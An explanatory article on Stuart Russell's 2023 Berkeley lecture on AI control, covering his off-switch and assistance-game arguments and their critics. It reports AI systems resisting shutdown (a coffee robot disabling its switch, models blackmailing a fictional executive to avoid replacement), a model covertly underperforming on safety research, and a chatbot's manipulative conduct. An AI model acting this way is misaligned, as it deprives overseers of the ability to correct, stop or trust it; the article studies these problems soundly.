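# Stuart Russell's 2023 Berkeley lecture "How Not to Destroy the World With AI"

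## What was the lecture, and what did Russell say in it?

"How Not to Destroy the World With AI" is a public lecture that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave at the University of California, Berkeley, on 5 April 2023. Russell discussed whether people can keep power over artificial intelligence (AI) that makes better decisions than they do, and how engineers would have to build it to make that possible. He argued that people would lose control of AI if companies kept building it the way they do now, but that a different design could avoid this. He also argued that governments should forbid the release of systems whose developers cannot show them to be safe.

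Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, a textbook first published in 1995. More than 1,500 universities use it, according to *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, UC Irvine's notice for another version of the talk. In the lecture, Russell attacks the way of building AI that generations of students learned from this textbook. He also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that works on keeping AI beneficial to people, and set out his case for general readers in the book *Human Compatible* (2019).

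### The event

CITRIS, a technology institute of the University of California, presented the lecture in its Research Exchange seminar series, and the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab co-hosted it. CITRIS's event page, *Stuart Russell on Ethical AI Decision-making*, lists both hosts but not the Simons Institute, a Berkeley centre for theoretical computer science. Russell spoke in the Banatao Auditorium in Sutardja Dai Hall. Admission was free, and CITRIS streamed the talk live on YouTube. UCTV, the university's television channel, broadcast a 58-minute recording, *How Not To Destroy The World With AI* (2023), on 16 June.

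The talk was the first of four lectures on the status and future of AI. The day before, CHAI's *Distinguished Lectures on the Status and Future of AI* (2023) announced three more speakers for the following Wednesdays: the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the computer scientist and statistician Michael I. Jordan, and the law professor Pamela Samuelson. But according to CITRIS's *Research Exchange lectures explore the future of AI*, the roboticist Sergey Levine took the second date. Gopnik spoke on 27 September instead, and the title given in CITRIS's *Alison Gopnik on Imitation and Innovation in AI* describes her subject as what four-year-olds can do and AI can't yet.

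Russell gave the lecture three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable large language model (LLM) on the market. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of human text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further after that, for instance to follow instructions. Later in March, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that tested an early version of GPT-4 on tasks from mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. They concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do any mental work that people can. The paper could not settle whether GPT-4 qualified, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and the researchers relied heavily on examples they had devised themselves.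 Still, a question that Russell had asked for years about future machines now applied to an existing product. He had also just signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

### The argument, in order

Russell began with the benefits of AI, which he estimated at $13.5 quadrillion, or 13,500 trillion dollars. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, gives the inputs to that estimate. Russell supposes that general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can quickly learn to do well at any task people do well, raises everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. He uses the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary. World output would then rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion.

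Economists turn a yearly gain into a single sum by discounting future money. They value a dollar that arrives next year at a little less than a dollar today, and one that arrives in fifty years at much less. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a gain that starts now and continues forever is worth its yearly amount divided by 0.05.

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion

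The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Russell gives $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. Raising the discount rate from 5 to 10 percent would halve the original figure. The calculation also subtracts no costs. But Russell needs only a rough magnitude, because he uses the number to explain why companies and states will not easily stop. Even one percent of the original figure, $135 trillion, is more than his starting figure for annual world output.

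I would be easier to doubt the tenfold rise itself.

The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed factories, railways, electricity and computers. Russell argues that another tenfold rise through AI would need no new inventions, because AI would apply existing ones more cheaply and on a larger scale. He acknowledges that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and perhaps raw materials would become more expensive.

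Russell then turned from the benefits of AI to a warning by Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, who said in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control. Russell attributed this risk to how the field defines its goal. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. The objective is whatever the designers build the machine to achieve, such as finding the shortest route or winning a chess game.

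People have objectives too, and Russell describes them using utility, a term from economics for a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. When outcomes are uncertain, according to the theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a commuter might get a utility of 10 from arriving on time and 0 from arriving late. A train with a 90 percent chance of being on time has an expected utility of 9, and a car with a 70 percent chance has an expected utility of 7, so the commuter should take the train. The hard part, for Russell's purposes, is that nobody can write down such numbers for everything people care about.

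Later that month, the blog New Savanna published a partial transcript, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), which quotes two stretches of the talk. In the first, about 36 minutes in, Russell changed one word of the standard model, in which machines are intelligent if their actions can be expected to achieve *their* objectives. He wants machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Designers would therefore build a machine with no fixed objective that must serve people's preferences without knowing them at the start, which Russell calls an assistance game. He told the audience that such a machine would let people switch it off, but he skipped the proof for lack of time.

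The second part, at about 51 minutes, dealt with language models. Russell said, "Imitation learning is not alignment." He argued that whether LLMs become aligned by learning to imitate people depends on the kind of goals they pick up, and that many human goals are ones nobody should want a machine to have for itself. Finally, according to the summary that CITRIS published, he called for a rethink of how companies develop AI and how nations regulate it.

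### How the talk changed between 2020 and 2026

Russell had been giving a lecture under this title for three years. He gave one in February 2020 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in New York, and gave an interview the same day to the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute. The interview already contains the core of his argument: the standard model, the wish that goes wrong because it is granted literally, and the complaint that investors are paying for a technology that nobody knows how to control. He discussed language only as an unsolved problem. He expected researchers to "figure out language" in the 2020s, and said that the assistants of the day could not hold a real conversation.

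The September 2020 version is better documented, because TU Wien's page for the online talk it hosted in Vienna, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence!* (2020), links to the slides. Russell's slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the benefits with a journey to Australia, which cost a billion dollars and took ten years in 1800 and now costs a thousand dollars and takes a day. They also include the $13.5 quadrillion figure, the assistance game and the off-switch, but nothing on language models, goals that machines learn by imitation, or regulation. Russell gave another version at UC San Diego that December, and King's report, *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2020), follows the same outline.

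As late as 2022, in *If We Succeed*, Russell called language models' understanding of language brittle and often "parrot-like", and thought it likely that the field would return to systems built on logic and probability in the coming decade. So far the opposite has happened. He also attributed the danger to fixed objectives "that we ourselves have inserted". That description fits a chess program well but an LLM less well, because an LLM's developers specify a training procedure and do not write down the aims that the finished system may end up with.

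Russell began to incorporate this difficulty into his argument in the 2023 lecture, and he later stated the new version more sharply. In *AI*, a talk subtitled "What If We Succeed?", Russell (2024) said that the problem had "gotten worse" because a system that imitates goal-driven people will probably acquire human goals and pursue them on its own account. His concern now included objectives that training instils without anyone choosing them, as well as bad objectives that people choose. In the same talk, he estimated that AGI would be worth at least around $15 quadrillion.

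The version at UC Irvine, subtitled "On Second Thoughts", belongs to this later period, though the university's notice is undated. Its abstract begins with media claims that AGI is within reach. The talk is unlikely to be earlier than spring 2023, because the speaker's biography lists the Allen Newell Award, and CITRIS's *Can AI can be regulated?*, from around the time of the open letter, describes Russell as a newly announced winner. Despite the subtitle, Russell retracts nothing in the abstract. He argues that Turing was right to worry but wrong to think doom inevitable, and that the remedy is still AI that is provably beneficial to humans.

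Russell has stayed sceptical that LLMs alone lead to AGI. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, at Oxford in February 2025 he rejected the forecast that AGI would arrive within a decade, partly because, he said, existing systems cannot stop and think about a hard question. That reason was already out of date. Five months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The case for control does not depend on when AGI arrives, however. If it comes sooner than Russell expected, there is less time to build the alternative.

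In January 2026, Russell used the title again for a conversation with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* at the DLD conference in Munich. The journalist Tanit Koch's column about the session, *Germansplaining*, describes a talk with much more evidence of trouble. Russell said that developers "grow" their systems and do not know how they work, and he pointed to experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid being switched off. He wanted developers to prove, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold. He also conceded that the first edition of his own textbook had missed the problem of badly specified objectives. His remedy had hardly changed since 2020. He still proposed a machine with no objectives of its own, which serves human interests while remaining unsure what they are.

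## Why did Russell expect humans to lose control of AI?

Turing's 1951 warning, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control, leaves open how this would happen. Russell supplied an account, and gave its fullest version in July 2023 in written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). It comes down to four premises:

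1. Intelligence gives power over the world.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. Any objective that people write down for a machine will leave out things they care about.
4. A capable machine will pursue that objective anyway, and will resist people who try to stop it.

If machines become more intelligent, and therefore more powerful, they would win a conflict with people, but that alone wouldn't cause one. The conflict would arise because the machine's objective is incomplete, and the omission is dangerous because the machine resists being stopped or corrected. If people could always stop the machine and correct it, a bad objective would be a bug like any other. Most of the dispute between Russell and his critics is therefore about the last two premises.

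Russell's confidence that machines would become smarter did not depend on LLMs. He told the Senate that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough, and that researchers still had to find ways to give machines a consistent internal model of the world, cumulative learning, and planning over long periods. He added that nobody could predict when they would do so. To show how unpredictable breakthroughs are, he cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Some of the weaknesses Russell listed in 2023, such as errors in multi-digit addition, are now out of date, which makes his premise that machines will become smarter easier to accept than it was then.

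### King Midas and the coffee robot

Russell calls what goes wrong when an objective is incomplete the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, so his food turned to gold too. In his 2020 slides, Russell makes the same point with a story about someone whose third wish is to undo the first two.

Omissions do so much damage because a machine gives no weight to anything its objective leaves out, so it will sacrifice any amount of what is missing for a tiny gain in what is listed. In his 2024 talk, Russell gave the example of an AI that prevents climate change by eliminating the humans who cause it. A weak machine with this objective might do little harm because it would find only the obvious measures. A stronger one searches more widely, which is why Russell warns in his slides that better AI means worse outcomes under the standard model.

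The example of the coffee-fetching robot shows why a machine would resist being switched off. The robot reasons that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it must disable its off-switch. Suppose its objective is worth 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected utility is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. That difference of 0.05 is enough reason for the robot to disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

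A designer could add a penalty for disabling the switch, and in this example any penalty above 0.05 would change the robot's choice. But the robot would still gain from other ways of keeping people from using the switch, such as hiding or talking them out of it. The designer would have to anticipate all of these. The argument applies only to machines that take their own off switch into account when they plan. A navigation app also has a fixed objective, but it only compares routes and cannot plan to stop its user from closing it.

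The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in *The New York Times* in 2019 that a machine can't have general intelligence without common sense and social judgment. LLMs have proved her partly right. An LLM asked to plan a coffee run will not suggest tasering the other customers, which Russell's robot goes on to do. But a machine can know what people want without having that as its goal. A machine whose only goal was to get coffee could use its knowledge of people to predict when they would interfere.

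### The test case of social media

Russell's present-day example is the social media feed. Companies build recommender systems, which choose the posts a user sees, to maximise clicks or time spent on the platform. A system can get more clicks by learning what a user wants, or by changing the user so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell used the example in his 2020 slides and again at the Commonwealth Club's *Beyond ChatGPT* event in 2023, two days before the Berkeley lecture. According to the excerpt in *Beyond Chat GPT, Russell on AI*, he told the Commonwealth Club audience that the algorithms had learned to manipulate users through "thousands of little nudges", and that making people more extreme seemed to work best.

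His evidence came mainly from theory and simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Anca Dragan, used simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see. In one comparison, a recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 when the researchers judged its choices by the tastes users ended up with, but −0.08 by the tastes they started with. When the researchers penalised it for shifting tastes, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. A system can therefore do well by its own measure while serving users' original tastes badly. The simulation does not show whether real feeds do this to real people.

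Russell told the Senate that outsiders could not test this at scale because the companies were too secretive. The same week, academics working with Meta published results from a large test. They had replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election, and found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, give a reason not to read too much into that result. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' political opinions slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage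 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that users follow new accounts while the algorithm is on, especially those of conservative activists, and keep following them after it is turned off. If so, an experiment that only turns the algorithm off will miss a change that has already happened.

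But neither switch affected affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other party. Other experiments did change it by altering which posts people saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as it loaded. Moving hostile partisan posts down for ten days narrowed the gap by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

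Researchers led from Russell's own centre ran a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Over six months around the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some of the alternatives favoured posts that both parties would value, and one added reliable news. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in feelings by 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. But users also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence.

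These experiments support Russell's claim that feeds can change people, though the effects are small. There is less support for his claim that feeds make people extreme, although *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. None of the field experiments measured whether users became more predictable, which is central to his explanation. Stray and colleagues found that their alternatives raised the time people spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day, so X's own ranking was apparently not maximising time on the platform, which is hard to reconcile with the view that feeds are powerful optimisers.

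Even if Russell were right about all of this, social media would illustrate only the problem of an incomplete objective, because a feed does not prevent engineers from rewriting it. Companies can change their ranking whenever they like, and if they leave a harmful one in place, they do so for business reasons.

### Why imitation might give a machine goals

Russell needed a separate argument for LLMs, because nobody writes down their objectives. He thinks this makes matters worse. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum that December, he wrote that with LLMs "we don't even know what their objectives are".

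Russell begins with training, in which an LLM learns to reproduce the words people write. People choose those words for a purpose, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. He expects the LLM to pick up the purposes too, much as a model trained on several languages at once learns to keep them apart. In 2024 he appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. If goals produced the behaviour, he argued, the simplest way to imitate it is probably to have something like those goals.

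In the Berkeley lecture, according to the transcript on New Savanna, Russell asked what would follow if machines acquired human goals by imitating people. Some human goals are common goals, which satisfy everyone who holds them, no matter who achieves them. If a machine paints the wall or limits climate change, everyone who wanted that is happy. Other goals are indexical, meaning they are tied to the one who holds them. Russell likes to drink coffee, and a helpful robot should learn to make him a cup, not to drink one itself. A robot that learned to want coffee would only be useless, but one that learned to want to rule the universe would be dangerous. Because people have many indexical goals and imitation does not filter them out, Russell concluded that imitation learning is not alignment.

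The distinction is useful, but it makes common goals look safer than they are. In 2023 Russell used limiting climate change as an example of a harmless goal, but a year later he used it as an example of a goal that could lead a machine to eliminate humanity. A common goal is safe only if the machine also takes into account everything else people want, so common goals have the Midas problem too.

An LLM might also imitate people with many different goals without adopting any of those goals, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Russell acknowledged that an LLM's goals need not be consistent, and that the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. But a system whose goals change with each conversation is poorly suited to taking control, which would require keeping the same goal across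 many situations.

### Sydney and the reporter

Russell's main illustration was a long conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on an early version of GPT-4 and called itself Sydney. The chatbot declared its love for Roose, told him that he did not love his wife, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes and programming languages. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Russell thought something Roose wrote had activated a "marry me" goal in the chatbot.

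A simpler explanation fits the transcript about as well. Roose had earlier asked the chatbot to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. Once several pages read like a melodrama, more melodrama is the most likely continuation, and a system trained to predict text will produce it. A single transcript can't establish which explanation is right, and one would want to see whether the chatbot changed its methods when they failed, or kept the same aim in a new conversation.

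The episode does show, more narrowly, that Microsoft released a product that persistently behaved in a way the company had not intended, and that nobody could explain why by looking inside it. For someone more vulnerable than Roose, it would have mattered little whether the chatbot had a goal or was playing a part.

### Three objections

Alison Gopnik, who spoke in the same lecture series, argues that LLMs are not agents. She made the case with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They compare LLMs to writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. Children explore the world and discover things nobody has told them, whereas an LLM summarises what people have already written. On this view, an LLM that has learned from the writing of ambitious people no more has goals of its own than a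 library that holds their books.

Russell accepts part of Gopnik's comparison of LLMs to libraries. He told CNN in May 2023 that a sheet of paper can carry intelligent words without being intelligent, and that nobody knew where LLMs fell between the paper and a human being. His best reply was in his December statement to the Senate, where he pointed out that companies were already using LLMs as components of systems that plan and act. That reply has become stronger since, because Gopnik's comparison fits a model that only predicts text, and LLMs are now also used to run programs and send emails.

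Michael I. Jordan, another speaker in the series, thinks people focus on the wrong problem when they picture one superior mind facing humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), he described an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots and warned of a raised risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics behind the warning came from an older, lower-resolution machine, and concluded that the spots were probably an artefact of the sharper image. Such bad advice could lead to risky and needless procedures on a large scale without any machine having a goal. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he argued that engineers should design whole systems of people, data and incentives with social welfare in mind.

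Social media fits Jordan's account better than Russell's, since so much depends on what companies earn from attention. But Jordan's argument is about priorities, and it gives no reason to think that a very capable machine with a bad objective would be safe. Russell often reasons about one person and one machine. He said in 2024 that he expected many machines serving many people to cooperate, but that nobody had yet proved that they would.

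Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made the most direct case against the idea that machines would resist human control. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals competing for status, whereas machines would have it only if engineers put it in. Russell answered on Facebook that year with the example of the coffee robot. If a machine's only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person might switch it off, then its best plan includes preventing the person from doing so. LeCun replied that anyone able to build such a machine would know better than to give it that objective without safeguards.

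By that point they were no longer arguing about dominance. LeCun is right that intelligence brings no desire for power, but Russell's argument does not require one. The remaining question was whether engineers would find good enough safeguards before the machines became hard to correct. That depends on how well developers can control what their systems learn, and there is now some evidence on this.

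### Goals in current models

Developers have come to use more reinforcement learning to train LLMs since the lecture. They let a model attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They already did some of this in 2023, using people's ratings of answers, which Russell compared to telling a dog that it is good or bad. Developers now also train models extensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs correctly. As late as July 2024, Russell said that LLMs were "not optimizing a fixed objective", but that description no longer fits.

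This weakens the imitation argument and strengthens the older one. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks encourages it to behave as if it had goals, whatever it absorbed from human text. The score is an objective that people wrote, and like other such objectives, it leaves out things that matter to them. Developers still can't be sure that the model has learned to pursue what they scored, so Russell's two worries now apply to the same system.

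In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed less when OpenAI framed the work as safety research than as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no such gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

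This is better evidence than the Bing conversation, because OpenAI compared matched tasks instead of interpreting one transcript. It supports Russell's claim that training can produce dispositions nobody chose. However, he had predicted goals such as gaining power or a spouse, whereas OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI said that for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. So a machine can undermine its developers for reasons that many people would share, which Russell's contrast between common and indexical goals does not cover. The case is still far from a machine that prevents people from switching it off. The nearest evidence for that comes from staged tests, such as Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers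 had deliberately left the models few other options, so the tests give little indication of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

In 2023 Russell said there was "no way to find out" what objectives an LLM had formed. Researchers can now do somewhat better. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that translating a model's internal activity into readable text was proving tractable, and that Anthropic was using monitors based on such tools in production. But fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and Lindsey's team did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Developers may therefore detect a bad objective by examining a model's internal activity, but if they find none, they can't yet conclude that the model has none.

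## How do assistance games work, and would such a machine let itself be switched off?

Russell's proposed machine would have no fixed objective, so his remedy does not depend on finding a bad objective inside a finished machine. He and three colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which defined what he now calls an assistance game.

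### The rules of the game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine. At each step both see the state of the world and each picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the two actions. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state, the actions and a parameter θ that stands for the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each value θ could take, and revises it as it watches the human. Both try to maximise their expected total payoff.

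The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, without instructions to do so. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot initially treats every such split as equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she prefers paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

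The hint works only if the robot assumes that the human may be giving hints. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what a robot should learn from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what she would have done if her preferences were different. A robot that is wrong about how people choose will misread them, and several of the objections below involve this problem.

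Games in which players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the players share all information except θ. Russell and his co-authors used this to turn the game into a problem for a single planner, an imaginary coordinator who does not know θ and writes instructions for both players in advance. The human's instructions cover every θ she might have, and the machine's cover everything it might see. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. Because only θ is hidden, the machine has to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, rather than the full history.

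That makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. If the human has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ (59,049) sets of instructions for her at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that removes this exponential factor and also works when the human is not perfectly rational. The coordinator is a fiction, since real people do not agree on a strategy with a machine before they start using it.

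### Why the machine would defer

Russell skipped the off-switch proof in the lecture, but it is short. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, introduced the small assistance game it uses. A machine is considering an action but does not know the action's utility for the human, U. It can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the machine off.

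A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, or max(U, 0) for short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

So the machine never does better by acting alone or switching itself off than by deferring to the human. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

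Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action in the bad case. This machine would therefore lose 4 by disabling its switch, unlike the coffee robot, which gained by doing so.

The gain comes from the link between her decision and U. A power cut that strikes half the time, whether the action is good or bad, would leave the machine with an average of 2, so it would protect itself against power cuts while leaving her switch alone. The proof also assumes that asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. If interrupting her reduced it by more than 4, the machine would go ahead without asking.

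People make mistakes, too. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring yields 8 − 12e, and the machine defers only while e is below 1/3. Its confidence matters as much as her error rate:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4 | 8 | defer |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 6.8 | defer |
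| 80% | 40% | 4 | 3.2 | act |
| 96% | 10% | 8.8 | 8.56 | act |

Suppose p is the machine's confidence that an action is good, and e is 0.1. On average, deferring saves 18(1 − p) by stopping bad actions and loses p by blocking good ones, so the machine stops deferring when p exceeds 18/19, or about 95 percent.

Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a machine also becomes harder to stop as it becomes more confident. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show that a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ defers exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the human is. If σ halves and μ stays the same, the machine tolerates only a quarter as much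 human error.

Designers can't just keep the machine very unsure of what people want, because a machine that underrates its own knowledge is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

### A machine that starts out wrong

So far the machine's estimate of 80 percent has been correct. If the true figure is still 80 percent, a machine with a faulty prior might estimate 99 percent. With a human who errs 10 percent of the time, that machine expects 9.7 from acting and 8.89 from deferring, so it acts. The human gets 4 on average, but would have gotten 6.8 if the machine had deferred.

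Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrated this objection with a programming error. An action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one machine out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine calculates +2 or +54. Both figures are higher than 1, so the faulty machine takes the action whatever the human orders. An off switch does not help, because the machine has no reason to obey it. The −50 outcome therefore occurs 5 percent of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game can ever earn.

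When Carey hard-coded the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human could again come out ahead, with an average of 0.9. But this worked only if the machine could not avoid the situation in which the button was available. Carey concluded that a shutdown button should not depend on an error-free prior, because it is meant for when everything else has failed. He wanted a small separate module, simple enough to verify, that the machine has no incentive to remove.

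Nayebi takes a similar approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He gives the machine separate objectives and ranks deference to humans and preserving humans' access to the off switch above the task. He proves that such a machine defers in a version of the game where neither the human nor the machine sees everything. This approach doesn't rely on deference following from uncertainty alone, as Russell hoped, so designers would have to write the deference objective correctly.

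*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a little human error can make a machine better off not deferring to a person. In its example, a machine is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, while deferring to her yields 40.5 if she always states her preference correctly. But she might mishear the question, lie, or not know what she wants. If she misstates her preference more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the machine does better to book without asking.

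Neth also separates deferring from learning, which the original paper treated as much the same. A machine that hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself is never worse off for listening, but it may still act against her answer. In the example above, suppose the machine is 96 percent sure and Alice errs 10 percent of the time. Her "no" lowers its confidence to 73 percent, but the action still has an expected utility of about 1.8, so the machine goes ahead.

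Russell's design was meant to spare engineers the impossible job of writing down the right objective. Neth replies that they would need the right prior instead, which would presumably be just as hard. I think "just as hard" goes too far, since a prior, unlike an objective, can be vague. But someone still has to get the prior roughly right, and the off switch is not a reliable safeguard if they get it wrong.

 

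### A machine that has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised an objection that applies even to a machine that learns well. According to *The problem of fully updated deference*, a machine that benefits from what people know about their own preferences could benefit more by extracting that knowledge and then acting alone. In the example, deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time yields 6.8. Disabling the switch, studying her until the machine knows whether the action is good, and then deciding yields 8. The machine will therefore disable the switch unless studying her reduces the payoff by more than 1.2.

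Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed this gap. In their model, the machine's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch. They warned that a machine with other sources might disable the switch and use those instead.

If the machine learns her preferences correctly, she loses nothing by this. The danger is that it studies her carefully but settles on the wrong preferences, because its prior or its way of interpreting her behaviour is faulty. It would then treat any attempt to correct it as interference.

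*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten blog post, quotes Russell and Yudkowsky arguing about this. Russell replied that the machine should begin with a weak prior and converge gradually. In the meantime, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He said it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. Even if they had excluded the exact truth, he added, a close substitute that gave people 99.9 percent of the possible utility would probably still leave them far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

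Lasting uncertainty is not enough to keep a machine deferring, however. If the human's answers become no better than a coin toss, the machine that is 80 percent sure gets 2 from deferring and 4 from acting, so it acts, even though it is as uncertain as before. Yudkowsky made the general point that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects the answers to help. Russell therefore needs uncertainty that people can keep resolving. That seems plausible while people keep meeting new situations and the machine can't predict their reactions, but less so as machines get better at predicting people.

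Another weakness of Russell's reply is that its 99.9 percent figure assumes the outcome is close to ideal, which a designer would have to show. By his own King Midas argument, an objective that is almost right can still lead to a terrible outcome.

Thorstad (2026) is less worried. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he argues that a machine can be far from perfectly aligned and still stop when it matters, because an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that something terrible is about to happen. The example supports this. If people who give an emphatic "no" are wrong 1 percent of the time, that "no" cuts the machine's confidence from 96 percent to about 20 percent, and it stops. But the machine must have an accurate estimate of how reliable such warnings are, and its goals must include avoiding the harm they warn of.

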